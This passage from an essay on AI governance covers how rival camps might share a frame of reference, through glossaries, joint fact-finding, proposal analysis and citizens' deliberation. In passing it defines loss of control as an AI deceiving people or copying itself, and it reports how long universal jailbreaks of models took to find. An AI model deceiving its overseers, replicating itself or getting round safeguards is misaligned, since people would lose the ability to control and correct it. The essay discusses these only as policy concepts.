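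Some entries could matter a great deal to an inspector. The 2022 edition defines dismantling a warhead as taking it apart, which includes separating the explosives from the nuclear material. Without such a definition, a country might take a warhead off its missile, put it in a warehouse and report it as dismantled.

*Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) describes how countries without nuclear weapons were still disappointed. The glossary's first edition borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and left out vocabulary about disarmament, and critics called it a distraction from disarmament itself. An official from one of the five powers replied that the idea came from treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that adopting old definitions reaffirmed them. But the countries without nuclear weapons mostly wanted to know when the others would give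 theirs up, which they couldn't learn from a glossary.

The treaty's members have since failed to agree on a substantive final document at three review conferences in a row. The United Nations records the failures of 2015 and 2022, and Lennon (2026) reports the third in *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*. In 2015 the members split over a timetable for discussing a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, although everyone presumably knew what the words meant.

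The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security since 2019. The participants soon found that they needed to know what the other side meant by its terms. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared their governments' published definitions, starting with six military terms such as "autonomous weapons systems". They decided against a shared definition, which would probably have been the vaguest one that both sides could accept. Each side now publishes its own glossary. Dong Ting, a participant from Tsinghua, told China Daily that the purpose was "understanding why we define things differently".

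"Loss of control" shows why this can be more useful than a compromise. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American side has since expanded, defines it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system can deceive them or copy itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition. It proposes that control is lost if humans can't effectively oversee the system and intervene, or if the system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended. The entry also includes terrorists learning from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

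A chatbot that unexpectedly criticises the Communist Party arguably meets the second half of the Chinese definition, even if its owner can switch it off immediately, but it doesn't meet the American one. So an American who heard Xi mention "loss of control" in July could have taken him to mean something narrower than he did. The Chinese entry also describes "safety guardrails" as controls that check and filter a model's inputs and outputs, which is far more specific than anything the two presidents announced in November.

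A glossary can also add to the confusion. The American one defines existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, though not necessarily permanently. A disaster that permanently injured 1.6 billion of the world's roughly eight billion people would meet this definition even if everyone expected humanity to recover. Researchers who worry about extinction use the term for something much worse, so an official who learned it from the glossary could talk with one of them at length before either noticed that they meant different things.

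The people who compile a glossary choose which risks it covers. The American glossary covers weapons, escalation and control but has no entry for unemployment or discrimination. An essay from Tsinghua CISS argues that labels for risk also serve the people who use them. American talk of "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while European talk of "trustworthy AI" builds on Europe's experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good" and argues that a few nations should not monopolise its governance. Even if the users of these terms agreed on what they mean, their interests would differ as much as before.

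The unofficial talks may have helped the two governments. Participants agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed a similar principle in November 2024. But leaders of two nuclear powers could easily have reached that conclusion on their own.

### Finding facts together

When opponents disagree about facts, each side tends to hire its own experts and dismiss the other's. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* recommends that they instead investigate together before they negotiate, jointly choosing the questions, experts and methods.

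The engineer and the tenants' adviser could start by writing down a question they both want answered, such as whether the model ranks people with irregular work lower when everything else is equal. They would then choose a statistician they both trust and agree on a method. The statistician might take 500 old applications, change only the employment history and run them through the model again. They would also agree beforehand on what result would matter, say an average fall of more than 20 places. If the average fall turned out to be 60, the engineer would find it hard to call the sample unfair after helping to choose it.

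The choice of experts can be as controversial as their results. CAO handles complaints about projects backed by the World Bank's private-sector arms. Its *Reflections from Practice Series 3* (2018) mentions disputes between companies and their neighbours over who studied a project's effects. Critics of the Dutch inquiry into integration likewise called its researchers biased. They could hardly have done so if they had helped to choose the researchers, but they could still have objected to the question unless they had helped to choose that too.

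Most of the evidence on such methods comes from environmental disputes. *Environmental conflict resolution* (Emerson, Orr and colleagues, 2009) uses a statistical model to compare 52 conflict resolution processes by whether the parties reached an agreement, how good it was and whether working relationships improved. It identifies effective engagement of the parties as an important factor. This is the nearest thing to a test of Appraise's second condition, but people who already expect to agree may engage more readily. The study also can't show how the disputes would have gone without a conflict resolution process, since all 52 had one.

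The evidence on joint fact-finding itself is thinner. *Building shared understanding and advancing shared governance through multi-stakeholder joint fact finding* compares cases on renewable energy, desalination and climate adaptation, and finds that the method can narrow disputes over data. Schenk (2016) found some value in the method in a Rotterdam case, but also problems with who represented each group and how far people could use the results. *Refining and testing joint fact-finding for environmental dispute resolution* (Gamman, McCreary and Brooks, 2001) is a better source on how to run the method than on how often it works, because in it three mediators review their own firm's cases, under the subtitle "Ten years of success".

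Some questions remain open however carefully people investigate. Egypt and Sudan are in a dispute with Ethiopia over its dam upstream on the Blue Nile. Water Diplomacy, a blog on such disputes, points out that no joint study can establish how much water the two downstream countries can count on while the dam fills. Even when people accept a study's results, they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Forecasters arguing about whether AI will kill everyone by 2100 face both problems, and their adversarial collaboration had much in common with joint fact-finding. Joint fact-finding seems more promising for questions about existing systems, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates or how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to vulnerable people.

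### Taking a proposal apart

Analysts can also make premises explicit by starting from a written proposal. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, published a method for this in November 2025. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, first identify why a proposal's supporters want to govern AI, what they want to govern, who would do it and how. (The lead author is Mina Narayanan, not Arvind Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*.) They then look for the assumptions that must be true for the parts to work together, by asking three questions:

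1. Which risks are important to reduce, and who should have primary oversight of the most advanced AI?
2. Who has to do the work, and are they able to do it?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

They applied the questions to five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 account of how it handles the most serious risks, a plan from the AI Now Institute and two other campaign groups, a paper by 24 scholars, California's SB 1047, and a framework from four US senators.

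SB 1047 shows how the method works. Its stated aim was to reduce the risks of the most advanced models while promoting innovation and fair access. It gave duties to developers, outside auditors, companies that rent out computing power, a state agency and the attorney general. Narayanan and colleagues end their analysis with the assumptions, so the last column below adds ways the bill's supporters and opponents could have tested them.

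| Question | What SB 1047 assumed | How the two sides could have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks, and who oversees? | The harms to prevent are mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and the state should do most of the overseeing. | Forecasts can show how likely such harms are, but not whether they matter more than discrimination. |
| Who does the work? | Independent auditors are available, officials can set technical thresholds, and computing companies can tell when a customer is training a covered model. | Count the qualified auditors and officials, and run a trial with one computing company. |
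| Would the tools work? | The computing power used in training is a good guide to danger, people can trace a harm to a particular model, and a developer can shut its model down completely. | Compare the dangerous abilities of large and small models, and hold a shutdown drill. |

Someone who says "I'm against SB 1047" could be rejecting any of these assumptions. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill mainly over the third row, because he thought size and cost were a poor guide to danger. An engineer might accept the threshold but doubt that there are enough good auditors. A civil rights campaigner might have neither objection but ask why the bill was about mass casualties. Only the campaigner's objection challenges the frame, and a shutdown drill would not address it.

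The comparison also showed that all five proposals assumed that standards for managing risk are necessary and that companies, users and governments need to share information. Four assumed that capable outside auditors exist, though Narayanan and colleagues cite research showing that auditors often lack independence and clear standards. The proposals agreed less about which techniques reduce risk. A government could therefore start by training auditors, before deciding which bill it prefers.

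However, the method has its own frame. Narayanan and colleagues selected proposals that dealt with the most advanced models and recommended concrete action, but made an exception for the campaigners' plan, which also addresses consumer protection and competition. Without that exception, hardly anything in the comparison would have represented the philosophical reading. Narayanan and colleagues also point out that a proposal's supporters don't necessarily reject an assumption it doesn't mention. Somebody would have to ask them to find out.

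*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare many more proposals. The tool scores how strongly a policy text emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It doesn't assess whether the policy would work. Carvão and colleagues say no such analysis can be neutral, so they publish the scoring rules and weights for others to dispute. They name environmental concerns as another possible goal but don't score them, an omission that an environmental campaigner could easily notice.

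### A shared evidence base

The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt to give everyone the same facts. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit and is modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, explained in Digital Watch's panel discussion *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) that more than 30 specialists wrote different sections of the 2026 edition and hundreds of people reviewed them. Over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations back the report.

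The 2025 edition of the global report on AI safety summarised evidence on privacy, copyright, the environment and biological attacks but made no policy recommendations, as Ali notes in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Leaving out recommendations makes the report easier for people with different politics to use.

The 2025 edition dealt with dissent mostly by describing the range of opinion. It reported that some experts found it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Sceptics and worried researchers could both recognise their views there. But the report didn't show how many experts held each view, or which assumptions had led them to it, as the adversarial collaboration had tried to do.

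Some of the report's evidence can support opposite conclusions. Clare said that at the start of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute could find a universal jailbreak, a single way around a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests, in minutes. With the latest models in early 2026, it took seven to ten hours. A company could present this as rapid progress, while its critics could reply that seven hours of work would not stop a determined terrorist. Both sides would be arguing from the same measurement, which is better than arguing about whether the safeguards had changed at all.

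The report covers general-purpose AI, so it is less useful to people worried about a facial recognition system or a model built only to rank housing applications. Dobbe objected that even within this subject, the 2025 edition left people out of its definition of a system. The report's scope matters more when people treat it as an entry requirement. Gregory Allen, who chaired Clare's panel, called it the minimum amount of knowledge needed to take part in the conversation. By that standard, a tenants' adviser would have to read a lot about general-purpose AI before discussing housing. The report works well as a shared account of what the models can do, but people still have to decide which questions belong in the debate.

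### From job programmes to the purpose of work

In 2026, the American think tank Fathom brought together policymakers, technologists, business leaders, religious groups, labour advocates and national security experts for three days. *Designing Our Collective AI Future* (Fathom, 2026) describes an exercise in which participants responded to a scenario where AI could replace every job by 2030. They arrived with programmes in mind, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and a universal basic income, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom thinks this new framing may be the exercise's most important result.

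It is also a good example of what Appraise meant by a policy answer to a philosophical question. Unemployment insurance assumes people will find work again, and retraining assumes there will be jobs to train for. Most people never need to mention those assumptions because everyone shares them. The scenario removed them, so participants had to consider whether work is mainly a source of income or also something people would miss if they had the money anyway.

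But the scenario had already ruled out several of the answers. If AI can do every job, retraining can't help much, so participants may only have been following the premise they were given. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could have rejected that premise. Fathom doesn't report how many people changed their minds or whether the changes lasted a month. Most of the discussion was also confidential, under a rule that forbids naming who said what.

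A more practical reason to prepare at home before negotiating abroad comes from another exercise, in which participants playing American and Chinese negotiators found it impossible to make progress with the other country until their own had a unified position on AI. The real American government faces the same problem, because Sacks and Amodei each have a good claim to speak for part of the country.

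### Delay, and who chooses the question

All this preparation takes time. The nuclear powers published the first edition of their glossary six years after deciding to write one. The American and Chinese specialists began talking in October 2019 and published their first glossary in August 2024. The Chinese entry on loss of control did not appear until December 2025. AI changed far more in that time than nuclear weapons do.

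Delay also favours whoever likes the status quo, which continues while people hold interviews and write glossaries. A company that wanted no rules could fund years of both to postpone them. Fathom similarly says that delay is itself a choice, and it recommends building safety nets that can grow with the disruption rather than waiting for people to agree on when it will come. Appraise accepts that governments have to make some rules while the larger conversation continues.

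But preparation doesn't have to take years. California's working group published its draft within six months of the veto. A convener can set a deadline and decide what will happen in the meantime. For example, the housing department could have a staff member check every ranking until the joint study was finished. The checks would cost the department money each week, so it would have a reason to finish the study, and applicants would not bear the whole risk of waiting.

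The more serious objection is that whoever organises the preparation can decide the result. An essay from the Edinburgh Futures Institute recounts that Britain announced its 2023 summit would focus on the grave risks of "frontier AI". Guests who wanted to discuss present systems therefore knew before they arrived that their topic was outside its focus. The nuclear powers chose the words in their own glossary and left out much of the vocabulary of disarmament. Fathom takes no money from AI companies, but it campaigns for governments to authorise independent organisations to verify AI systems, and its account of the workshops recommends this. The participants may have agreed, but a reader can't tell how much of the recommendation came from them.

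Conveners can limit their influence by letting participants correct the interview summary and add questions to the agenda, and by publishing the questions they left out and why. Splitting the cost between opposing sides would also help, though campaign groups and tenants' associations can seldom pay as much as companies. Interviewers can keep asking whom else they should talk to until nobody suggests a new name or raises a new objection. This is less likely to reach people none of the interviewees know, and they may include many of those the technology affects most.

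## What deliberation among citizens changes

Drawing names at random can reach people whom no interviewee would have suggested. In a citizens' panel or a deliberative poll, organisers bring people chosen this way together for a few days to learn about and discuss a subject, then compare their views before and after.

### How a panel works

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in spring 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Missions Publiques (2024), a consultancy that ran the panel with two other firms, reports that the organisers posted 16,200 invitations to random addresses and that 1,170 people (about 7%) accepted. They drew 60 of these people, balancing region, language, age, sex and social background, with extra places for the young. Each participant received €320. The organisers also arranged childcare, and hotel rooms for people who lived far away, because otherwise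 the panel would have filled up with people who had time and money to spare. Only three participants dropped out over the three weekends.

A deliberative poll is a more standardised form of citizen deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin of Stanford University was the first to run one. Participants answer a questionnaire and receive a briefing with arguments for and against each option. They then spend a weekend in small groups, where a moderator keeps anyone from dominating but doesn't push the group towards agreement. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, participants answer the same questionnaire again. A citizens' panel usually finishes with a joint report, but participants in a deliberative poll don't vote or write one. A reporter for Democracy Journal who watched a poll explained that this is because no political authority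 is waiting for their judgment.

A group invited at random can still be unrepresentative, because people choose whether to accept. The Belgian participants rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 before the panel began, and they gave 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that AI has many useful applications. People who found the subject boring or hated it probably didn't accept the invitation.

### Agreeing about the disagreement

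Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation and deepen public judgment. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, think consensus is rarely possible in a society where people hold different values, though many theorists once hoped that free discussion among equals would produce it. They also think consensus is unnecessary, and propose aiming for meta-consensus, in which people still disagree but agree on what a reasonable disagreement about the subject looks like.

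They distinguish three kinds of meta-consensus. Normative meta-consensus means that people accept each other's values as legitimate, even if they would rank them differently. A researcher who fears extinction would accept that it matters who owns the most powerful machines, and a campaigner against monopoly would accept that it matters whether anyone can switch them off. Epistemic meta-consensus means that people accept each other's beliefs as credible and relevant. A sceptic could think AI will never escape human control and still regard the opposite view as one a sensible person might hold. Preference meta-consensus means that people agree on which options are acceptable or on how the options relate to each other.

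Together, these kinds of meta-consensus describe a shared frame of reference precisely, because they divide it into parts that can each be missing without the others. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration could state each other's arguments, but many sceptics doubted that long chains of theory were useful for predicting the future. That is a gap in epistemic meta-consensus, which discussing values would not close. Dryzek has also written that meta-consensus makes collective decisions easier, whether people make them by bargaining, voting or some other method.

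Every meta-consensus excludes some claims, and somebody has to decide which ones. Dryzek and Niemeyer would exclude claims that rest only on research by partisans, such as studies that oil companies pay for to cast doubt on climate change. This rule would be very hard to apply in AI, because much of what anyone knows about the most advanced models comes from the companies that sell them, and foundations worried about catastrophe fund a good deal of the research on it. Applying the rule strictly would exclude evidence that both sides need.

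### A vote that runs in a circle

Preference meta-consensus has a mathematical side, which shows what it can do for a group that never agrees on the answer. Suppose a country is choosing between a pause in the development of advanced AI (A), mandatory testing (B) and no new rules (C). Its citizens fall into three equal groups, named here after their first choices:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
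|---|---|---|---|
| Pause group | A, pause | B, testing | C, no new rules |
| Testing group | B, testing | C, no new rules | A, pause |
| No-rules group | C, no new rules | A, pause | B, testing |

The no-rules group ranks testing last because it thinks half-measures like testing entrench large firms, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals can't. It sees a pause as at least stopping everyone.

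Two-thirds of the citizens prefer a pause to testing, two-thirds prefer testing to no new rules, and two-thirds prefer no new rules to a pause. These majority preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whoever chairs the meeting can choose the result by setting the order of the votes, because the option held back until the final vote wins. If the first vote is between a pause and testing, the pause wins and then loses to no new rules. If it is between testing and no new rules, testing wins and then loses to the pause.

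Suppose the citizens deliberate and come to see the options as points on a line from strictest to loosest: pause, testing, no new rules. The no-rules group still wants no new rules, but its second choice is now testing, because testing is closer to what it wants than a pause is. This changes its ranking from CAB to CBA. Testing then beats the pause with the votes of the testing and no-rules groups, and beats no new rules with the votes of the testing and pause groups. Nobody's first choice has changed, but testing is now a stable winner and the chair can no longer pick another.

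Rankings that fit on a line in this way are called single-peaked. Each person has a favourite point and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everybody's rankings are single-peaked on the same line, majority preferences can't form a cycle. If the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option in a one-to-one vote.

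But strictness is only one possible line. The same three groups could order the options in two other ways, and each would produce a different winner without changing anybody's first choice:

| What the line measures | Order of the options | Whose ranking changes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strict the policy is | Pause, testing, no new rules | No-rules group, from CAB to CBA | Testing |
| How much it helps large firms | Testing, no new rules, pause | Pause group, from ABC to ACB | No new rules |
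| How much permanent bureaucracy it needs | No new rules, pause, testing | Testing group, from BCA to BAC | Pause |

The option in the middle of the line always wins. An organiser who gets everyone to think in terms of strictness therefore does a lot to get testing adopted, perhaps without noticing, because strictness seems a natural way to arrange rules.

It also matters why the no-rules group changed its mind. Its members might have learned that a law could make the largest companies pay for their rivals' tests, which would answer their objection to testing. Or they might have just got used to talking about strictness all weekend, in which case a reasonable worry about monopoly disappeared from the vote because it couldn't be expressed on a scale of strictness.

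Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that agreeing on a line may not be much easier than agreeing on a policy, because everyone has to give the words the same meaning and accept the same facts about where each option belongs. For example, people who agree that strictness is what matters could still argue for a long time about whether a six-week pause with exemptions is stricter than a testing law that lets the government block a release. Ottonelli and Porello also think that demanding a single line is hostile to pluralism, because much of politics is arguing over what words like "equality" should mean, and anyone who doesn't fit the line starts to look irrational. People have argued over what "safety" should mean in the same way.

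The objection is strong against a single agreed line, but weaker against meta-consensus in general. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a jury of 12 citizens who considered the future of a road through a rainforest in northern Australia. There were five options, from sealing the road to closing it, and at the start none was the first choice of more than four jurors. The jurors came to think that any open road would keep attracting development, so the real choice was between closing it and everything else. Seven ended up in favour of closing it. Majority preferences can't form a circle when only two options are left, and the jurors didn't have to agree on a line to narrow the choice to two.

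### What happened in nine deliberative polls

Real groups are too large and mixed to fit a line perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. They look for the line that suits the most people and calculate

$$S = \frac{m}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the group and $m$ is the number whose rankings are single-peaked on that line. In the example, $S$ was two-thirds before the discussion, which is the lowest possible value for three options if nobody is indifferent between any of them, and 1 afterwards.

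*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports this calculation for 13 issues in nine deliberative polls. Six of the polls were about electricity in Texas. Of the other three, one was about the British monarchy, one was about Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and one was about an airport and the sharing of property taxes around New Haven, Connecticut.

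On average, $S$ rose by 0.10. The largest rise was on tax sharing in New Haven, from 0.52 to 0.80, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure learning, participants' scores rose by an average of 22 points out of 100. $S$ rose more among participants who finished with more knowledge (0.15) than among the rest (0.05). People who do well in a quiz may be better at ordering options anyway, so this doesn't prove that learning caused the change. An experiment within the New Haven poll is better evidence. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed taxes first. In both groups, most of the rise in $S$ on taxes came during the discussion of taxes.

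Agreement did not generally increase. In one of the Texas polls, about 69% of the participants who gave a clear first choice initially chose wind and solar power. After the weekend, the most popular choice was conservation, with 51%. The participants had become more divided over what to do, yet the share whose rankings fitted a common line had risen from 41% to 56%. This comes close to measuring meta-consensus without consensus, although people's rankings can fit a line even if they don't have it in mind, and some participants may just have copied politicians they trusted.

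The improvement was limited to issues that people had not thought about much. On the three issues that were already prominent (the monarchy, the republic and the airport), $S$ didn't rise on average. It rose among the better-informed participants and fell among the others. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) found in computer simulations that rational deliberation tended to create circular majorities instead of removing them when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

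These results suggest that deliberation about AI might help most of the public a lot. Few voters name AI as the most important problem facing their country, so most people are in roughly the position of Texans before they heard about electricity planning. But people who argue about AI professionally have had fixed opinions for years. They resemble the biased participants in the simulations, and List and colleagues' averages give little reason to expect a weekend of deliberation to help them much.

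### Panels on AI

In November 2023, Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, brought together 11 members of the public as the People's Panel on AI. They attended public events held around the Bletchley Park summit and wrote recommendations. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* lists the panel, along with an open letter, among its activities to influence that summit and later ones. The panel could realistically influence only the later summits, because governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, before the panel had finished. Eleven people are also too few for a before-and-after survey to mean much. The panel showed that ordinary people could follow the discussion and contribute to it, but it did not show what the wider public would think after doing the same.

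In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford ran a much larger exercise with Meta, a deliberative poll in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Most of them were willing to accept chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta, which makes chatbots, wanted advice on designing them, and participants could give it without saying whether a company like Meta should own lonely people's most private conversations.

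The Belgian panel started from broader questions. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised it and chose AI as the theme because the subject had become so prominent. The organisers asked how citizens saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. The citizens picked the topics within these limits. The organisers avoided opening with a lecture on the challenges of AI because they thought it would impose a framework on the panel.

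They did impose one, though, by deliberately leaving out how the technology works. They explained that the citizens' expertise was "social and human, not technological", so they had decided in advance that the panel would mostly hold the philosophical conversation. The citizens didn't entirely keep to it. They suggested letting the EU inspect the data that companies use to train their models and giving it the power to force misused systems off the market, ideas that an inspector could turn into rules. They also wrote that AI should help humans rather than replace them, and that nobody should be left behind. People who had never joined either camp seem to have moved between the two readings without much trouble.

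Missions Publiques measured the citizens' attitudes at the start and the end:

| Statement (1 = completely disagree, 5 = completely agree) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my professional life | 4.4 | 4.4 |

These shifts are large, and the organisers took them as confirmation that panels transform people, but it's hard to say whether the changes are improvements. A person may come to trust AI more because they understand it better, or because they enjoyed a weekend with people who are enthusiastic about it. The citizens had watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications on the first day. There was no comparison group and, unlike in many of the deliberative polls, no test of what anyone had learned.

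The questionnaire also asked how people felt about AI rather than how they would rank policies, so nobody can tell whether the panel moved closer to single-peakedness. The citizens approved nearly all of their nine key messages almost unanimously. They didn't have to rank them, which made agreement easier, as it had for the governments that signed the summit declarations. One message called for both global agreements on AI and continued rapid development in Europe, and the panel left others to decide what to do when the two conflict.

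There is little sign that the panel changed policy. The EU's institutions had agreed on the AI Act a month before the invitations went out. The Belgian government offered the results as inspiration for the EU's next five-year agenda, but this did not oblige anyone to act on them. According to a notice from Press Club Brussels, a gap remained between the AI Act and the citizens' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and the environment.

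More recently, the EPFL AI Center (2025), part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with democracy researchers at the University of Geneva. The assembly lasted four full days and was meant to let citizens help shape AI rather than passively undergo its effects. Here too, the host institution had a stake in AI, although its partner in Geneva was mainly interested in the method.

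### An AI that drafts the common ground

Moderators and meeting rooms are expensive, which limits how many people can deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a cheaper method in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate laws are those that everyone affected could accept after free discussion.

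Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members write criticisms of the chosen draft, and the system uses these to produce a revised statement.

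The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. Afterwards, groups had often moved towards a common position. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a more representative sample.

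The human mediators were other participants, so the 56% figure is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues also pointed out that it doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Critics have also objected to the name, because Habermas wanted people to give each other reasons, whereas the members of these groups never spoke to each other and only exchanged written messages with a machine.

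The system also has a problem when people start from different premises. It searches for a text that everyone will endorse, and the engineer and the tenants' adviser could both endorse a call for safe AI without agreeing on much else. Participants found the system's statements clear, which is some evidence that it doesn't succeed by being vague, but the questions were ordinary ones about British policy, such as the voting age, and everyone understood the terms. In AI policy, it might be better to ask the system for a statement of what the group disagrees about that every member accepts as fair. That statement would be a draft of a meta-consensus, and the members could correct it in the same way.

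The Belgian organisers used GPT-4 to summarise recordings of the citizens' discussions. They reported that the summaries mostly matched the facilitators' notes, although some laptop recordings were too poor to transcribe. Two academics who observed the panel called the transcription test unsuccessful.

### Who sets the terms, and who is missing

The two academics, Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, make larger complaints in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). They describe the Belgian panel and an earlier European one on virtual worlds as exercises that built support for policies already favourable to big technology companies. The Belgian organisers asked how AI should develop, which excluded the question of whether it should. They also stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, and most of the invited experts presented AI's potential positively.

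The panel on virtual worlds, which Missions Publiques also helped to run, had a cruder version of the same problem. The organisers showed 150 citizens a promotional film by the carmaker Renault about its own use of the technology, but presented no critical view. In the final working session, a participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

Petit and Oleart attended every session of both panels, although in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking small groups. Their case is strongest on how the organisers framed the questions. It is weaker on the result, because citizens who want the power to force products off the market have not simply endorsed what big companies want, and people may favour investment in AI without being steered. But the voting example shows how much can depend on the framing even when the organisers are honest. If the agenda does not include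 a pause, a citizen who wants one has to choose between the remaining options, and that choice will appear in the report as support.

Organisers can reduce this danger by asking people who disagree to write the list of options. For the deliberative poll on reforming American democracy described in Democracy Journal, liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the proposals. A similar committee for AI would need someone who wants a pause, someone who wants no new rules and someone who thinks both are focused on the wrong question. Citizens could also have the right to add an option on the first day.

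Deliberation can also free people from someone else's framing of an issue. In the Australian referendum, voters who wanted a directly elected president joined monarchists in opposing the proposal on the ballot, under which parliament would choose the president. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, this coalition had persuaded people that the choice was between politicians and the public. After the deliberative poll, participants saw it mainly as a choice between a republic and the monarchy.

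Among participants who gave a clear first choice, support for the proposal rose from about 21% to 64%. A few weeks later, about 55% of Australian voters rejected it, but nearly all of them had not taken part in the deliberation. The results aren't strictly comparable, because participants chose among three options and voters between two, but there is no sign that the participants' change of mind spread very far. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came.

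The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, thinks this is a problem of principle as well as publicity. If a government follows a panel, everyone else has to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose and whose reasons they haven't heard. A panel seems easier to defend if it only gives advice. It can tell legislators which objections still stand after a weekend of argument, and the legislators still have to persuade the voters.

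The last difficulty is that random selection leaves out the people who are in dispute. A few dozen citizens may agree about what the choice is, but Dario Amodei and David Sacks will still disagree about it afterwards, and so will the unions and campaign groups. These people usually appear before a panel only as witnesses, if at all. Petit and Oleart would prefer a process that connects citizens with parties, unions and other organised groups, because those are the bodies that can carry a conclusion into politics.

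Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a case in which the opponents did take part. In the 1990s, between 60 and 70 people met with a mediator, monthly and later weekly, to advise Colorado on preventing HIV. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to continue until the group treated AIDS as a public health issue rather than a moral one, but to the Christians it was entirely a moral issue. Neither side changed its values, but both eventually accepted that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral views. They then agreed on a list of measures that included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians disliked. After they had finished, the mediator suggested that everyone go home when a discussion about whether being gay was a choice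 threatened to turn into a serious row.

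## Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The mediator in Colorado could send everyone home because the group had already agreed on a list of measures to prevent HIV. Its members did not need to agree about homosexuality to do this, and discussing it for another hour might have undone their agreement. People who argue about AI safety may not need a shared frame of reference either. They could look for measures that each side supports for its own reasons, without trying to agree on those reasons.

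The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He was mainly explaining how judges decide cases. One judge may value free speech because democracy needs it, and another because adults should be able to say what they think. They can still agree that the police were wrong to stop a particular march, and give a modest reason that commits neither of them to the other's philosophy. Sunstein thought this was respectful as well as convenient, because the court can rule against people without telling them that their deepest beliefs are false.

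One example is the preparation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

Sunstein also described the reverse case, an incompletely specified agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Either kind of agreement can produce a signed text, so an observer of AI policy can easily mistake one for the other.

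### A limit of 14 days

Britain set one of the clearest precedents in 1984. Doctors had delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation six years earlier, and researchers now had human embryos in their laboratories. Some people believed that an embryo had the same right to life as a child, while others saw it as a cluster of cells. The government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules.

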